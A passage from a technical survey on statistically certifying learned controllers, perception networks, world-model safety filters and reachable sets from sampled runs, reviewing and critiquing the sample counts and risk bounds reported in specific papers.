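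The planner makes errors because it considers only four combinations and works from noisy state estimates, and the network adds errors of its own. Karg and colleagues could not bound these errors mathematically. Instead, they raised the planner's minimum height by a safety margin of 0, 2, 4 or 6 metres, trained a network for each margin and tested all four on the same simulated 60-second runs. They scored each run by the kite's lowest height relative to 100 metres.

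They set ε = 0.02 and β = 10⁻⁶, allowed three failures and divided β among the four networks. The explicit formula then requires 1,388 runs. (Solving the binomial condition numerically gives 1,138.)

| Safety margin | Runs without a failure | Fourth-worst run | Average thrust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 660 of 1,388 | 1.68 m too low | 227.5 kN | No |
| 2 m | 1,380 of 1,388 | 0.27 m too low | 226.0 kN | No |
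| 4 m | 1,385 of 1,388 | 0.32 m above the limit | 224.2 kN | Yes |
| 6 m | 1,387 of 1,388 | 1.82 m above the limit | 222.2 kN | Yes |

They preferred the 4-metre network, which gives up only 1.5% of the thrust. A zero-failure test would have rejected all four networks, including the one that failed once. The numerical score also implies, with the stated confidence, that at most 2% of the 4-metre network's runs bring the kite below about 100.3 metres. This guarantee covers 60-second runs of the simulated kite under the assumed wind and noise, and does not establish that a real kite behaves like the model.

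Karg and colleagues also tested the 4-metre network with normal, beta and Pareto distributions in place of the uniform ones, and it failed in one, one and three runs respectively. Each result is a separate certificate for the distribution tested and does not show that the original certificate holds for distributions they did not try.

Finally, they simulated the 6-metre network with the microcontroller's computing delay, and 14 of the 1,388 runs failed. That is 1.0%, not the 0.86% they report, and their test allows only three failures. The binomial bound for 14 failures is about 2.9%, so this test does not certify the delayed controller at 2%, even though fewer than 2% of the runs failed.

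### Counting steps as samples

Akella and Ames (2022), in *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems*, turned the test into a scenario program with one variable. They treat the controller as a black box, so the method could be used on a neural network, although they tried it on conventional controllers for small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot. The user supplies a barrier function h, which is nonnegative as long as the system is safe. For the wheeled robots, h is the distance between the closest two robots minus the distance they must keep. The program finds the largest γ for which

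h(next state) ≥ γ · |h(current state)|

holds at every sampled step. If γ is 0.95, no sampled step used up more than 5% of the remaining safety margin. If γ is negative, at least one sampled step ended in an unsafe state, and the engineer has a counterexample.

Akella and Ames simulated three robots in 100 runs of 100 steps each and obtained γ = 0.953. They counted the 10,000 steps as independent samples, which gives ε = 0.0014 for β = 10⁻⁶. But the steps of a run follow from the same starting positions and destinations. There were therefore only 100 independent scenarios, which support a bound of about 0.13. In a second test, with four robots and runs of 200 steps, their bound halved to 0.0007, although a longer run gives the robots more chances to collide.

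They also treat the probability of a bad step as equal to the probability of a bad run. Even if the steps were independent, a 0.14% chance of a bad step could mean that 14% of 100-step runs contain one. Both problems disappear if the engineer records only the worst ratio in each run and counts each run as one sample. A bound of 0.14% then requires about 9,900 runs.

The conclusion was probably correct for the simulator, where the failure rate in 50,000 fresh runs was close to zero, but the original 100 runs did not establish it. On the physical robots, γ was −3.06 because the robots came too close in one of 100 runs. The method works well for finding such failures, since a counterexample is valid even if the runs are not independent.

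Some later researchers built run-level testing into the training loop. Others argued for safety without relying on the network, and used sampling only to measure performance.

### Testing inside the training loop

If a finished network fails its test, the test alone does not show how to improve it. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) addresses this by alternating training with statistical model checking, which checks a formal requirement by simulating random runs. Any run that fails becomes a training case. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) uses the same procedure.

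In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) add a growing operating region. They begin with an ellipsoid of starting states in which a linear controller is provably stable if a linear model of the system is accurate. They train a network on scenarios from this region with an evolution strategy, which simulates whole runs with random changes to the weights and moves the weights towards the changes that worked best.

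The procedure then tests the network on fresh scenarios. If the network breaks a constraint or misses the required total reward, the failed scenarios join the training set, training resumes and the check restarts from zero. Once the network passes, the procedure lengthens one axis of the ellipsoid and repeats. If it cannot find a network that passes on the larger region, it restores the last successful one and stops extending that axis.

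The method was tested on a cart that balances a pole and on a quadrotor drone, with ε and β both 1%, for which the zero-failure bound requires 459 runs. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the original ellipsoid for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone. The difference comes mainly from the number of state variables, which is four for the cart and twelve for the drone. In both cases, the axes grew by an average factor of about 1.57.

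The size of the region also affects what the guarantee means. Scenario starting points are drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid, and the drone's original region makes up only 0.45% of the enlarged one. A network that failed from every starting point in the original region could therefore satisfy a 1% bound on the failure probability over the enlarged region. Curcio and colleagues also report results for the original region, which a user who starts the drone there would need.

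Networks trained with four standard reinforcement learning methods did much worse. Their average rewards had levelled off during training, but they broke a constraint in 7% to 20% of runs on the cart's enlarged region.

The paper does not mention dividing β among the repeated checks, so the 99% confidence does not cover the whole procedure. Dividing β among up to 100 checks raises the number of failure-free runs required per check from 459 to 917, which takes little computation compared with training.

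The statistical bound covers simulated runs only, and Curcio and colleagues also tested the networks on hardware. On the physical cart without added disturbance, a network trained with sensor and motor noise settled in 58 to 85 steps, while the linear controller took at least 953. With a large fan blowing at the drone, the linear controller failed, and the noise-trained network followed its path with the smallest average error.

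However, passing the check was not enough to predict success. Networks from the first training stage had passed the same kind of check on the original region, but one of them, trained without noise, failed to stabilize the cart, and neither of the drone's first-stage networks completed the course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region indicates whether a network is ready for deployment. The results from these two systems make that plausible, but it does not follow from the sampling theorem.

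Training also took a lot of computation. On 1,000 processor cores, it took about 2.5 hours for the cart and between 14 and 32 hours for the drone. The reinforcement learning networks took about 4 and 10 hours to train on a single core.

### Putting a learned planner behind a safety check

Early work on learned versions of MPC either bounded the network's error in imitating the planner or tested the resulting closed loop. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) instead builds on a design by Hose and colleagues in which safety does not depend on the network's accuracy.

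The network proposes a complete sequence of inputs for the planning horizon. Before the system acts, a program simulates the proposal with the model. It accepts the proposal if the predicted path satisfies every constraint, ends in a safe terminal region and has an objective value at most slightly worse than that of a stored backup plan. Otherwise the system follows the backup. The program then moves the chosen plan forward by one step and extends it with a simple terminal controller to form the next backup.

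If the first plan is feasible, the system always has a feasible plan, whatever the network proposes. This guarantee is deterministic and uses no samples. It requires a correct model, exact state measurements and a terminal controller that keeps the system in the terminal region. Clement and colleagues proved the terminal condition for a vehicle and a robot arm, but checked it only numerically for a quadcopter and a chain of masses.

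Sampling measures how useful the network is. Each network went through 3,000 test runs, which measured how often the program accepted its proposals and how far the total cost differed from that of full MPC. By Hoeffding's inequality with β = 0.05, the robot arm uses at least 94.3% of proposals on average, and the average cost gap is at most 2.8%. These bounds apply to averages, so an individual run can be much worse. They also don't cover collisions, which the safety check has to prevent. The networks broke a constraint in 0.6% to 7% of runs without the check and in none with it.

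A decision takes less than half a millisecond, compared with an average of 12 to 35 milliseconds for full MPC. The network's benefit depends on the first plan. When that plan was nearly optimal, following the backup alone gave a cost at most 1.6% higher than full MPC. When the robot arm started from a poor plan, the cost was 71% higher than full MPC with the backup alone and 5% higher with the network.

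### Getting the guarantee from the training data

Testing on fresh runs uses data that could have improved the controller. Pick-to-Learn avoids this by changing how the training algorithm receives its data, which keeps the complexity small enough that the same runs can both train the controller and certify it. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method from machine learning to controller design.

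Suppose the engineer has 2,000 pendulum scenarios. The procedure is as follows.

1. Start with a default network and an empty training list.
2. Simulate the current network on every scenario that is not on the list. If it passes all of them, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the scenario that it handles worst, such as the one with the largest lean.
4. Retrain the network on the scenarios on the list and return to step 2.

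Garatti and Campi's 2024 bound converts s, the number of scenarios on the final list, into a limit on the risk. For a list of 20 scenarios, the limit is the 2.8% from the earlier example. The network doesn't have to pass the scenarios on the list, because the bound already counts them as failures.

The proof relies on the fact that the procedure returns the same network if we remove scenarios it never picked. The worst scenario at each step is on the list of picked scenarios, so it is still available and still the worst. The procedure therefore makes the same picks in the same order and stops at the same point, which makes it a compression scheme of the kind the bound requires. If the final network fails on a new scenario, the procedure would not have stopped there had that scenario been in the data. The risk is therefore no larger than the probability that one more scenario would change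 the list, which the theorem bounds.

The training algorithm can be anything, including a local optimizer that finds poor solutions, as long as its random seed stays fixed. Each retraining can start from the previous network. Scenarios used to train the default network do not count towards N.

The engineer must also be able to replay a recorded scenario with a new controller. A recording of a gust is enough if the engineer has a good model of the pendulum, but a video of a run with an old controller is not. The guarantee therefore covers new gusts from the same source acting on the modelled pendulum.

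An extended version lets the engineer stop early. The bound then depends on the number of scenarios on the list plus the number of remaining scenarios that fail, much as it does with penalized relaxation. It can also certify several cost limits for one controller if the engineer divides β among them.

### What the experiments show

Paccagnan and colleagues compare Pick-to-Learn with held-out testing only for estimating a reachable set, not for designing a controller. From 2,000 simulated end states of an oscillator, Pick-to-Learn produced a set with an average risk bound of 3.4% at β = 0.01. For a risk bound at least as good, the typical set from held-out testing had an area of 0.406, compared with 0.362 for Pick-to-Learn.

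The first control example compares Pick-to-Learn with PAC-Bayes on a linear system with one state variable and two controller parameters. A run fails if its cost exceeds a fixed limit. PAC-Bayes selects a probability distribution over controllers and penalizes its distance from a distribution fixed before the data arrive. With 128 scenarios and β = 0.01, the average risk bound was 29.4% for Pick-to-Learn and 35.3% for PAC-Bayes. The true risks were 16.4% and 17.9%, respectively.

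The gap between 29.4% and 16.4% comes mostly from the small sample. If a finished controller with the same true risk failed in 21 of 128 fresh runs, the binomial bound would still be about 25%. Pick-to-Learn used the same 128 scenarios to produce both the controller and the bound, which added about four percentage points to the bound. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (2026) reports that bounds of this type are tight, so a better formula would not help much.

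Only one example uses a neural network controller, which steers two robots from random starting positions through a narrow gap without a collision. Paccagnan and colleagues computed risk bounds for it, which an earlier PAC-Bayes study of the same task had not done, probably because of the computation involved. The bounds limit the probability that the total cost, which includes a penalty for collisions, exceeds a chosen value. The stability of the closed loop follows from the network's special structure and does not depend on the samples.

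In another example, a drone has to reach a target in gusty wind without entering forbidden areas. The comparison method builds a set of simplified models that contains the true system with high confidence, then designs a controller for the worst of them. With 50 recorded gust sequences and β = 0.008, it guaranteed a success probability of 38% on average. Pick-to-Learn used the same design method without requiring the models to contain the true system, and guaranteed 64%. The design method assumes that successive gusts are independent, but the Pick-to-Learn bound holds even if they are not.

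Held-out testing might have given an equally good guarantee here. If the engineer had designed the controller from 25 of the gust sequences and tested it on the other 25, the guarantee would also have been about 64% with up to three failures.

A convex design with linear feedback must use a single Lyapunov function to prove stability for every sampled system, as in Calafiore and Campi's example with two gains. In the last example, Paccagnan and colleagues instead gave each system on the list its own Lyapunov function. This made the problem non-convex, but the list was short enough for a local solver to handle. As they widened the uncertainty, the convex method eventually failed to find a controller for the 10,000 sampled systems, while Pick-to-Learn still found one.

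### Choosing between fresh tests and Pick-to-Learn

With 2,000 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, Pick-to-Learn gives a bound of 2.8% if it stops after 20 picks. Training on 1,000 of the scenarios and testing on the other 1,000 gives a bound of 1.4% if the network never fails, and at most 2.8% if it fails up to six times. Held-out testing can therefore give a tighter bound. Pick-to-Learn's main advantage is that all 2,000 scenarios can influence the design, which should matter most when data are scarce or rare cases are hard to find. The evidence for this in control is still limited, because the published comparison with held-out testing covers only the oscillator.

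Pick-to-Learn also takes more computation. With 20 picks, the engineer must train the network 20 times and simulate about 42,000 runs to find the worst cases. Adding several scenarios at a time reduces this work, but the list may then become longer than necessary, which weakens the bound. If the task needs hundreds of picks, both the training time and the risk bound may be unacceptable, and the engineer finds this out only after training.

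If a fast simulator is available, freezing the network and then testing it is usually the better choice. This works for a network that someone else trained and requires no change to the training method. The engineer can still train on the worst cases, as in Pick-to-Learn and as Curcio and colleagues do with their failed scenarios, and base the guarantee on the fresh runs alone.

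## What can samples certify about a perception system?

Suppose the engineer replaces the pendulum's angle sensor with a camera. A perception network estimates the rod's angle from each image, and the controller acts on that estimate. If a simulator can render realistic images, the engineer can still test whole runs as before, with lighting and background added to the scenario. A separate certificate for the perception network is useful when no such simulator exists, or when the same network must work with several controllers.

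Perception is harder to certify than control. "The rod leans less than 30 degrees" is a simple inequality in the angle, but nobody can write a formula that identifies the images in which it is true. There is no exact model of how the angle, the light and the dirt on the lens produce an image. The controller also influences which images appear. If it lets the rod swing widely, the camera records large angles that a steadier controller would avoid, and the network may perform poorly at those angles.

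Sampling requires only images and, for most purposes, the correct answers, without a formula or an exact model. It does not remove the dependence on the controller, and what the engineer counts as one sample largely determines how well a certificate accounts for that dependence.

### Output bounds under random noise

*Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) uses a four-step procedure to bound the outputs of a fixed network whose input is random.

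1. Define a safety level aᵀy + b for each output y, which is negative if the output is unsafe.
2. Choose a family of sets with p adjustable numbers, such as balls with centre c and radius r.
3. Draw N random inputs and record the network's outputs y₁ to y_N.
4. Among the sets that contain every recorded output, find the one with the highest value of its lowest safety level minus a penalty on its size.

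For ordinary balls, the last step is the scenario program

maximize b + aᵀc − r‖a‖ − λr², subject to ‖yⱼ − c‖ ≤ r for j = 1, …, N,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The program is convex in c and r however complicated the network is, because the network enters only through its recorded outputs. The convex theorem and its explicit formula, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + p), therefore apply with d = p. With confidence 1 − β, a new output then falls inside the set, and has at least the set's lowest safety level, with probability at least 1 − ε.

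Anderson and Sojoudi tried this on a network with five inputs, two outputs and hidden layers of 35 and 30 units. With ε = 0.1, β = 10⁻⁵ and p = 3, they needed 291 samples, and each program took about 15 seconds to solve. Without a size penalty, the certified safety level was 42.72, but the set was far larger than the region of actual outputs. With a size penalty of λ = 1, the set fitted the outputs closely and the safety level fell only to 42.48.

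The theorem requires the engineer to fix the family of sets before drawing the samples, but this experiment used ellipses whose shape came from the same 291 outputs. Using a separate batch to choose the shape would meet this requirement. An engineer who only wants the safety level can skip the set. By the zero-failure argument, the lowest level among 110 random outputs is a valid bound at the same ε and β.

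The exact binomial sum has since reduced the number of samples needed from 291 to 159, and the later non-convex theory and Pick-to-Learn allow sets that follow a curved output region more closely. But an output bound does not establish that the outputs are correct, since a network that reported an angle of 3 degrees for every image would have a very tight bound.

### Treating the estimation error as a disturbance

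The engineer needs labeled images to check the network's estimates. A temporary sensor on the hinge can supply the true angle φ for each image, and the error e is the network's estimate minus φ. The controller's designer can then treat e as another disturbance, like a gust, and ignore the images.

Suppose that an analysis of the controller, simplified here by leaving out the rod's speed, gives

|φₜ₊₁| ≤ 0.9|φₜ| + 0.5|eₜ| + 1

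in degrees, where the final 1 covers the strongest gust. If the lean is at most 30 degrees and the error at most 4, the right-hand side is at most 27 + 2 + 1 = 30. A rod that starts within 30 degrees therefore stays there as long as every error in the run is at most 4 degrees, so

P{the rod passes 30 degrees} ≤ P{|eₜ| > 4 for at least one t}.

The samples have to bound the right-hand side of the inequality. If the error is at most 4 degrees on each of 1,375 independent labeled images, then with β = 10⁻⁶ it exceeds 4 degrees on at most 1% of new images from the same source. This bound applies to a single image, but the inequality requires one for a whole run. Adding up 1% over the 200 images of a run gives 200%, which is not a useful bound. To get 1% per run this way, the engineer has to bound the probability of exceeding 4 degrees by 0.005% per image, which takes about 276,000 labeled images.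 Those images must also be representative of the ones this particular controller will produce.

A single error limit is also crude, because a large error does little harm while the rod is nearly upright. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy* argues that fixed error bounds are too rigid for varied conditions, and instead uses a model whose probabilities are known only to lie within intervals.

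### One frame or one environment

If a perception system has an error rate of 1% per frame, the probability that a 1,000-frame run contains an error can be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on how the errors are spread across runs. A run contains ten bad frames on average. If the errors were independent, only about one run in 23,000 would have none, but real frames are dependent. If low sun blinds the camera throughout 1% of runs and the network is otherwise perfect, 99% of runs have no bad frames. If every run has exactly ten bad frames, no run is free of them.

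The dependence also affects how the engineer counts the data, because frames from one room, like the steps of one robot run, are not independent samples.

The alternative is to sample whole environments and score each one by the worst error in any frame from any position the robot might occupy. If a new environment has an acceptable score with probability 1 − ε, then with that probability every frame recorded in it is acceptable, however many there are. The score covers all positions, so it does not depend on which ones the controller visits.

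In *Perceive With Confidence*, Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a four-legged robot crossing a room full of chairs. A pretrained network draws boxes around the obstacles in each depth image. Each calibration room's score is the smallest margin by which the boxes must be enlarged to cover the visible obstacles from every position in a fixed set. They used 400 simulated rooms, with ε = 0.15 and β = 0.01. The binomial condition for a finished controller then allows the chosen margin to be too small in 43 of the rooms. The resulting margin was 0.75 metres.

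Enlarging every box by 0.75 metres would leave the robot little space, so the software combines frames and treats a spot as free if any frame shows it as free. One bad frame could therefore mark a spot occupied by a chair as free, but no frame is bad in a room where the margin is sufficient. A planner keeps the robot inside the free area and away from states where a collision is unavoidable. The collision probability in a new room is therefore at most 15%, provided the obstacles stand still and the robot knows its own position.

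For comparison, Mei and colleagues calibrated the same network on its error averaged over rooms and positions, which gave a margin of only 0.05 metres.

| | Worst error per room | Averaged error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rooms with a missed obstacle | 0% | 54% |
| Simulated rooms with a collision | 0% | 14% |
| Collisions in 30 real rooms at 0.4 m/s | 10% | 50% |
| Collisions in 15 real rooms at 1.5 m/s | 20% | 67% |

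When the planner was changed to favour progress towards the goal more strongly, the averaged method missed an obstacle in 64% of simulated rooms, far above the permitted 15%, while the room-level method missed one in 2%. The perception network and the rooms were the same as before.

The hardware results support the method but do not confirm the 15%. Three collisions in 30 rooms are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 24% at 95% confidence. The real rooms also contained four to eight chairs, while the calibration rooms had one to five, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the real rooms. The calibration checked only a finite set of positions, because checking all of them is impossible.

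The worst-case score can also make the robot too cautious. When the simulated chairs stood at an angle to the walls, the boxes fitted them badly and the margin rose to 1.10 metres, which sometimes left the robot stuck. Replacing the boxes with a predicted map of occupied space let the robot reach the goal much more often at the same risk level.

### Safety monitors on learned models

Many recent robots plan with a world model, a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent, and predicts how an action will change it. A safety filter uses the latent to give each proposed action a risk score and switches to a backup such as braking if the score exceeds a threshold. Conformal calibration can use recorded hazards to set this threshold so that the filter accepts a new hazard with probability at most ε. This bound holds for any latent, even one that omits the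 hazard.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) gave an example of such an omission in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. A ball moves through a maze with a randomly placed block that is visible to the camera. They set ε to 2% and calibrated the filter on 598 hazards. It accepted 1.8% of new hazards overall, but 15.3% of those caused by the block. The overall rate was low because most hazards came from the walls, which the filter could detect from the ball's position and speed.

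The latent retained almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and harmless in the other. The filter classified both scenes in every pair the same way. No threshold can fix this, but a separate encoder trained only on safety labels can. With that encoder, the filter accepted 2.9% of block hazards and refused 16% of safe actions, down from 30%. These guarantees cover the random actions in the recorded data, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending them to a planner's own actions for future work.

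Sometimes a camera cannot reveal the hazard. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. They calibrated the filter on 50 spills, with a target of accepting at most 12%. With only a camera, the filter allowed seven spills in 50 trials with a full bottle, or 14%, close to the target. But it also stopped 82% of the harmless pours with an empty bottle, compared with 40% when the robot also had a touch sensor. The camera-only model had assigned low probabilities to many real spills, so the calibrated filter had to refuse any pour with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more.

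A threshold also cannot fix a bad backup. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, which did not use conformal calibration, a camera-only filter had to keep wax from overheating on a hotplate. Its backup left the pan in place in 17 of 20 trials. When they trained the world model to predict infrared images too, the backup lifted the pan every time, although the robot still used only the ordinary camera.

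Other monitors are designed to detect when the world model itself is unreliable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) measures the model's uncertainty by the disagreement among several predictors, and treats a situation as unsafe if the disagreement exceeds a conformally calibrated threshold. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested this monitor on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed, because all the predictors made similar wrong predictions.

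Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent with the one computed from the next image. If the two differ, their filter checks a wider range of possible latents around the next prediction and acts on the most dangerous one. It steered the car away in time. They also replayed recorded runs on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato into a bin. When the images arrived late, their filter prevented about twice as many failures as the best alternative. When the arm jerked, Seo and colleagues' monitor also worked well.

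The theorem behind the new filter bounds how often the model's error exceeds the filter's allowance, not how often the robot fails. With the settings Cao and Bansal use for their simulated arm, the error may exceed the allowance in up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step run, and even that bound holds with only 95% confidence. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal note that this may be false once the filter starts making recovery moves that the calibration data do not contain.

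## Can sampled trajectories bound where a learned system will go?

A reachable set contains every state a system can be in at a given time, for given starting states and disturbances. For the pendulum after ten seconds, it is a region in the plane of angle and speed. Formal tools can compute reachable sets from a system's equations, but a learned controller often runs inside a simulator too complex for these tools. An engineer can still run the simulator many times and fit a set around the final states.

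### Fitting a shape around the endpoints

Devonport and Arcak, in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, turned this idea into a scenario program. The engineer draws N starting states and disturbances at random, simulates each run to time T, and records the final states x₁ to x_N. The last step is to find the smallest set of a chosen shape that contains all of them. For an ellipsoid, the program is

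minimize −log det A over A and b, subject to ‖Axᵢ − b‖ ≤ 1 for i = 1, …, N,

where A is a symmetric matrix that sets the size and orientation of the ellipsoid, and b sets its position. The objective is the logarithm of the volume, up to a constant. As with Anderson and Sojoudi's output bounds, the program is convex however complicated the system is.

The number of design variables, d, is therefore the number of parameters that define the shape. With n state variables, A has n(n + 1)/2 free entries and b has n, so d = n(n + 3)/2. A box needs only 2n numbers, the lowest and highest value of each state variable, and the engineer can take them directly from the endpoints without a solver. The table uses the explicit formula N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹.

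| Shape | d for n = 2 | Samples | d for n = 12 | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 5 | 1,029 | 90 | 4,429 |
| Box | 4 | 989 | 24 | 1,789 |

The exact binomial sum lowers the sample counts for the ellipsoid to 616 and about 3,150. Using a box instead saves almost no samples for the pendulum, which has two state variables, but more than half for a drone with twelve. However, a box fits badly when the state variables rise and fall together.

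Devonport and Arcak tried the method on a powered leg brace that helps its user stand up from a chair in 3.5 seconds. The model has six state variables and 12 parameters that depend on the user's weight, which could vary by 5%. Using a slightly sharper formula with the same ε and β, they needed 1,510 runs for a general ellipsoid and 1,036 for one whose axes line up with the state variables. The 1,510 runs took over an hour to simulate, and the fitting took 24 seconds. The general ellipsoids contained at least 99.2% of the states at each of the three instants they checked in a test on 46,052 fresh runs.

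The guarantee limits the probability that a run ends outside the set, but not how far outside it ends. The ellipsoid may also contain large regions that no run reaches. The true reachable set depends only on which starting states and disturbances are possible, whereas the estimate also depends on how often the engineer samples each of them.

If the engineer only needs to check whether the rod ends up beyond 30 degrees, they can skip the set and run the zero-failure test, which takes 405 runs at the same ε and β. A set is more useful when the unsafe region is not known in advance, for example because obstacles move. The 5% bound then applies to any unsafe region that does not touch the set.

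### Sets with holes and separate pieces

An ellipsoid or a box can be a poor description of where a nonlinear system goes. Devonport, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions*, used a more flexible shape. Let z(x) be the list of all products of the state variables up to degree r, including the constant 1. The empirical inverse Christoffel function is

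C(x) = z(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ z(x), with M = (1/N) Σᵢ z(xᵢ) z(xᵢ)ᵀ.

The estimated reachable set contains every x for which C(x) is at most α, the largest value of C at any sampled endpoint.

C(x) is the reciprocal of the smallest average square, taken over the endpoints, of any polynomial of degree at most r that equals 1 at x. If x is far from the data, some such polynomial is close to zero at every endpoint, so C(x) is very large. If x lies among the endpoints, a polynomial of limited degree cannot fall to zero quickly enough on all sides, so C(x) stays small. The set therefore follows the data. For r = 1 the sets are ellipsoids. Higher degrees allow curved boundaries, holes and separate pieces.

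The guarantee comes from learning theory. The estimated set has a violation probability of at most ε with confidence 1 − β if

N ≥ (5/ε) [ln(4/β) + C(n + 2r, n) ln(40/ε)],

where C(n + 2r, n), a binomial coefficient, is the number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree 2r. Devonport and colleagues applied this to the Duffing oscillator, a chaotic system with two state variables. With r = 10, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, the polynomial has 231 coefficients and the bound requires 156,626 runs. The resulting set followed the cloud of endpoints closely and left out an empty region in the middle. Only about 0.002% of fresh runs ended outside it, so the bound was very conservative.

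Later the same year, *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Support Set Estimation with Christoffel Functions* (Devonport, Yang and colleagues, 2021) derived a PAC-Bayes bound that depends on the data. For the same oscillator with ε = 0.1, this bound reduced the number of runs from 70,307 to 11,000.

Splitting the data reduces the number of runs even further. *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction* (Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi, 2023) computes C from one batch of endpoints and α from another. Because C is fixed before the second batch is drawn, only α depends on that batch, and the zero-failure bound applies. For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, the second batch needs 405 runs, whatever the degree and the number of state variables. The first batch must be large enough to determine the shape, but the guarantee does not depend on its size.

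Tebjou and colleagues call the 2021 theorem a conjecture because they think its proof ignores that C and α come from the same endpoints. This objection looks mistaken, because the learning-theory bound covers every set that a polynomial of degree 2r can define, including one chosen using the data.

In their experiments, sets with the same guarantee differed widely in how closely they fit the true reachable set, which consisted of four separate squares. They used 8,000 endpoints to determine each set's shape and 2,000 to choose its level. Every method had the same bound, about 0.2% with 99% confidence. The Christoffel set of degree 6 wrongly included 49.5% of the surrounding unreachable area, and the degree 18 set included 7.2%. A set built with Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector, included 92.9%.

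### Counting the endpoints that matter

A non-convex set can also be certified without splitting the data. In *Nonconvex Scenario Optimization for Data-Driven Reachability*, Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak (2024) count the endpoints that determine the set and convert that count into a risk bound.

The simpler method divides the state space into a grid and keeps every cell that contains an endpoint. One endpoint per occupied cell is enough to reproduce the set, so the complexity s is the number of occupied cells. The risk is the chance that a new endpoint lands in an unoccupied cell, and estimating it is the same problem as estimating the chance of finding a new insect species. For the Duffing oscillator with a 20 by 20 grid, 1,000 endpoints occupied 67 cells, which gave a risk bound of 25.1% at β = 10⁻⁹. The method satisfies the consistency conditions of Garatti and Campi's 2024 bound, which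 would lower the figure to about 13%. A finer grid follows the data more closely but has more occupied cells, which weakens the guarantee.

The second method adds up a few bell-shaped bumps, called radial basis functions, and keeps the region where the sum exceeds a threshold. A solver makes the bumps as narrow as possible while keeping every endpoint inside the region. To find the complexity, Dietrich and colleagues leave out each endpoint in turn, solve again, and count how often the widths change. With 3,000 endpoints, this took 22 minutes for the oscillator and 5.5 hours for a drone model with six state variables.

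This count may understate the true complexity, which would make the resulting bounds too low. The algorithm places the bumps by clustering all the endpoints and keeps the bumps fixed while it counts, so the count leaves out the endpoints' influence on the bumps' positions. The algorithm also doesn't check that the counted endpoints reproduce the set on their own, as the theorem requires.

### Fitting by any method and testing on fresh runs

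The holdout method avoids the count: the engineer fits a set to some of the endpoints by any method, tests it on the others and applies the binomial bound used for a finished controller. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on the same bump-shaped sets, with 3,000 endpoints in total and β = 10⁻⁹. The table gives the best of the paper's nine splits.

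| System | Method | Endpoints for fitting | Endpoints for testing | Risk bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | Holdout | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.8% | 10–15 s |
| Oscillator | Counting | 3,000 | None | 3.5% | 22 min |
| Drone | Holdout | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.9% | 35–50 s |
| Drone | Counting | 3,000 | None | 5.1% | 5.5 h |

The sets were almost the same size under both methods, so fitting them to fewer endpoints did little harm. Extreme splits between fitting and testing worked poorly. With only ten oscillator endpoints for fitting, the set was too small and the bound was 77.6%. With only ten for testing, the set was good but the bound was 87.4%.

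Holdout gives a better risk bound partly because the counting method uses the 2018 bound. The drone's 5.1% corresponds to a count of 22, for which the 2024 bound would give about 2.3%, close to the holdout figure. But the 2024 bound requires the consistency conditions, which the local solver used here may not satisfy. The difference in computing time remains with either bound.

Like Pick-to-Learn, counting is mainly useful when runs are scarce, for example when they are recorded from hardware. Dietrich and colleagues also show that the number of samples needed to rule out violations using a known limit on slopes grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

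### One moment or the whole run

Each set so far describes a single moment. The pendulum's set at ten seconds can be entirely safe even if the rod swings past 30 degrees at four seconds and recovers. A reachable tube covers all times from the start to T.

To get the same guarantee for a tube as for a set at a single step, the engineer has to treat the whole run as one sample and count it as a failure if it leaves the tube at any step. Fitting a separate set at each of the pendulum's 200 steps is not enough, just as an error rate per camera frame does not give the same error rate per run.

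Dietrich and colleagues did this in 2025 for a linear system with two state variables. They fitted one bump per time step to 1,500 runs and tested the tube on another 1,500, of which 138 left it at some point. This gives a risk bound of 14.4%. They suggest making the bumps wider. If the engineer enlarged all the bumps by the same factor until the tube contained every test run, the bound would drop to 1.4%, because only that factor would depend on the test data. The tube would be larger, and the guarantee would still cover only the steps at which the simulator records the state.

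### Neural reachable tubes

Reachable sets can also be computed backwards from the unsafe states. The backward reachable tube contains every starting state from which the system enters an unsafe state before time T, even with the best possible control. All other starting states are safe if the controller acts well enough.

Let ℓ(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest unsafe state, negative if x itself is unsafe. The value function is

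W(x) = the maximum, over all ways of controlling the system, of the smallest ℓ during the run from x.

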